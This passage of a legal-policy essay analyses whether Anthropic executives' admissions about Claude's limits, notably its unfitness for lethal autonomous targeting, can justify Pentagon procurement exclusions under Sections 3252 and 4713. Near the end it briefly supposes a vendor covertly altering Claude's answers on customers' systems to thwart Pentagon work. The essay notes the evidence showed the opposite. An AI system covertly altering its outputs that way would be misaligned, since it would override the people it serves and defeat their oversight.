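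But holding a company to its word is different from proving a danger. Courts often trust a statement that hurts the person who makes it, since people seldom invent facts against themselves. A manufacturer's admission that its brakes fail is good evidence about the brakes. An AI company's claim that its model is frighteningly powerful is harder to classify, because investors and customers can also take it as a sign that the model is very good. If Sacks was right in 2025 that Anthropic gained from spreading fear, the company's warnings were partly advertising, and officials should have discounted them and run their own tests.

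The Pentagon had a similar problem with Amodei's honesty. The day before Hegseth announced the label, Michael wrote on X that Amodei "is a liar and has a God-complex", according to the FIRE brief. DoW gave little weight to Amodei's assurance that Anthropic did not object to the military operation one of its executives had asked about, but DoW's defenders have relied on his descriptions of Claude's values and dangers. An agency can distrust an executive's promises and still believe his admissions, but it needs a way to decide which statements to believe other than whether they help its case. Independent testing is the obvious way to do this.

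### One statement, three responses

The weapons dispute is a good test of how much a single admission can justify. Kaplan told the California court that today's AI systems, Claude included, "are not capable of reliably carrying out lethal autonomous warfare". If he is right and DoW believes him, DoW could decline to buy Claude for the job, exclude it from one system, or bar contractors from using it.

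Suppose the Army wants software for a drone that will choose and attack targets by itself. Kaplan's statement is an excellent reason not to buy Claude for the drone, but not a reason to stop using Claude to translate manuals. The Army could reject Claude for the drone without a formal finding, though under *Umbehr* (1996), the trash hauler's case, it could not do so to punish Anthropic's speech. The danger of such punishment is slight here, because the Army would be following Anthropic's advice.

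Now suppose the Army has hired another company to build the drone, and that company plans to put Claude in it. The Army has good reason to prevent this. The simplest way is to write into the contract that no language model may select targets, or that any model must first pass a demanding test. Either rule would also apply to models from OpenAI and Google, as it should, because those companies' own employees say their models have the same weakness.

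The Army might prefer to use the supply chain laws. Section 4713 is precise enough, since it allows an exclusion as narrow as "a single covered procurement", as TechNet noted in its brief. But Kaplan's admission doesn't fit either law's definition of risk. Section 3252 requires that an adversary sabotage or subvert a system, and an honest warning about a weakness does neither. Section 4713 requires that somebody "manipulate" the product, which Katsas read to mean arranging or controlling it. Nobody arranged for Claude to be bad at choosing targets; Anthropic never trained it for that work. Even on the broadest reading a court has adopted, the admission describes an inadequate product, which agencies deal with through ordinary specifications and tests.

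To use Section 4713, the Army would need a different statement, such as Anthropic's account of training Claude to refuse certain tasks. That account describes control over the product, but it supports the exclusion only if the refusals would affect the drone. The Army could test whether they would.

Finally, suppose that DoW forbids all its contractors to use Claude in their work for the department. The ban would cover a shipyard that uses Claude to summarize safety rules and an accounting firm that uses it to check invoices for the Navy. Kaplan's admission has nothing to do with either of them. An invoice error can be corrected, unlike a missile strike on the wrong building. An official who cites the admission to justify this ban needs another reason to think that Claude is dangerous in a shipyard's office.

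DoW also said that it no longer trusted Anthropic. Kaplan's warning does not justify that distrust, because a company that tells the military not to rely on its product for killing people gives the military reason to believe what it says about the product. Only a different kind of statement would support a ban on contractors, such as Anthropic saying that it could access its customers' systems and would change Claude's answers there if it disapproved of their work for the Pentagon. The evidence in California showed the opposite for the models DoW had deployed.
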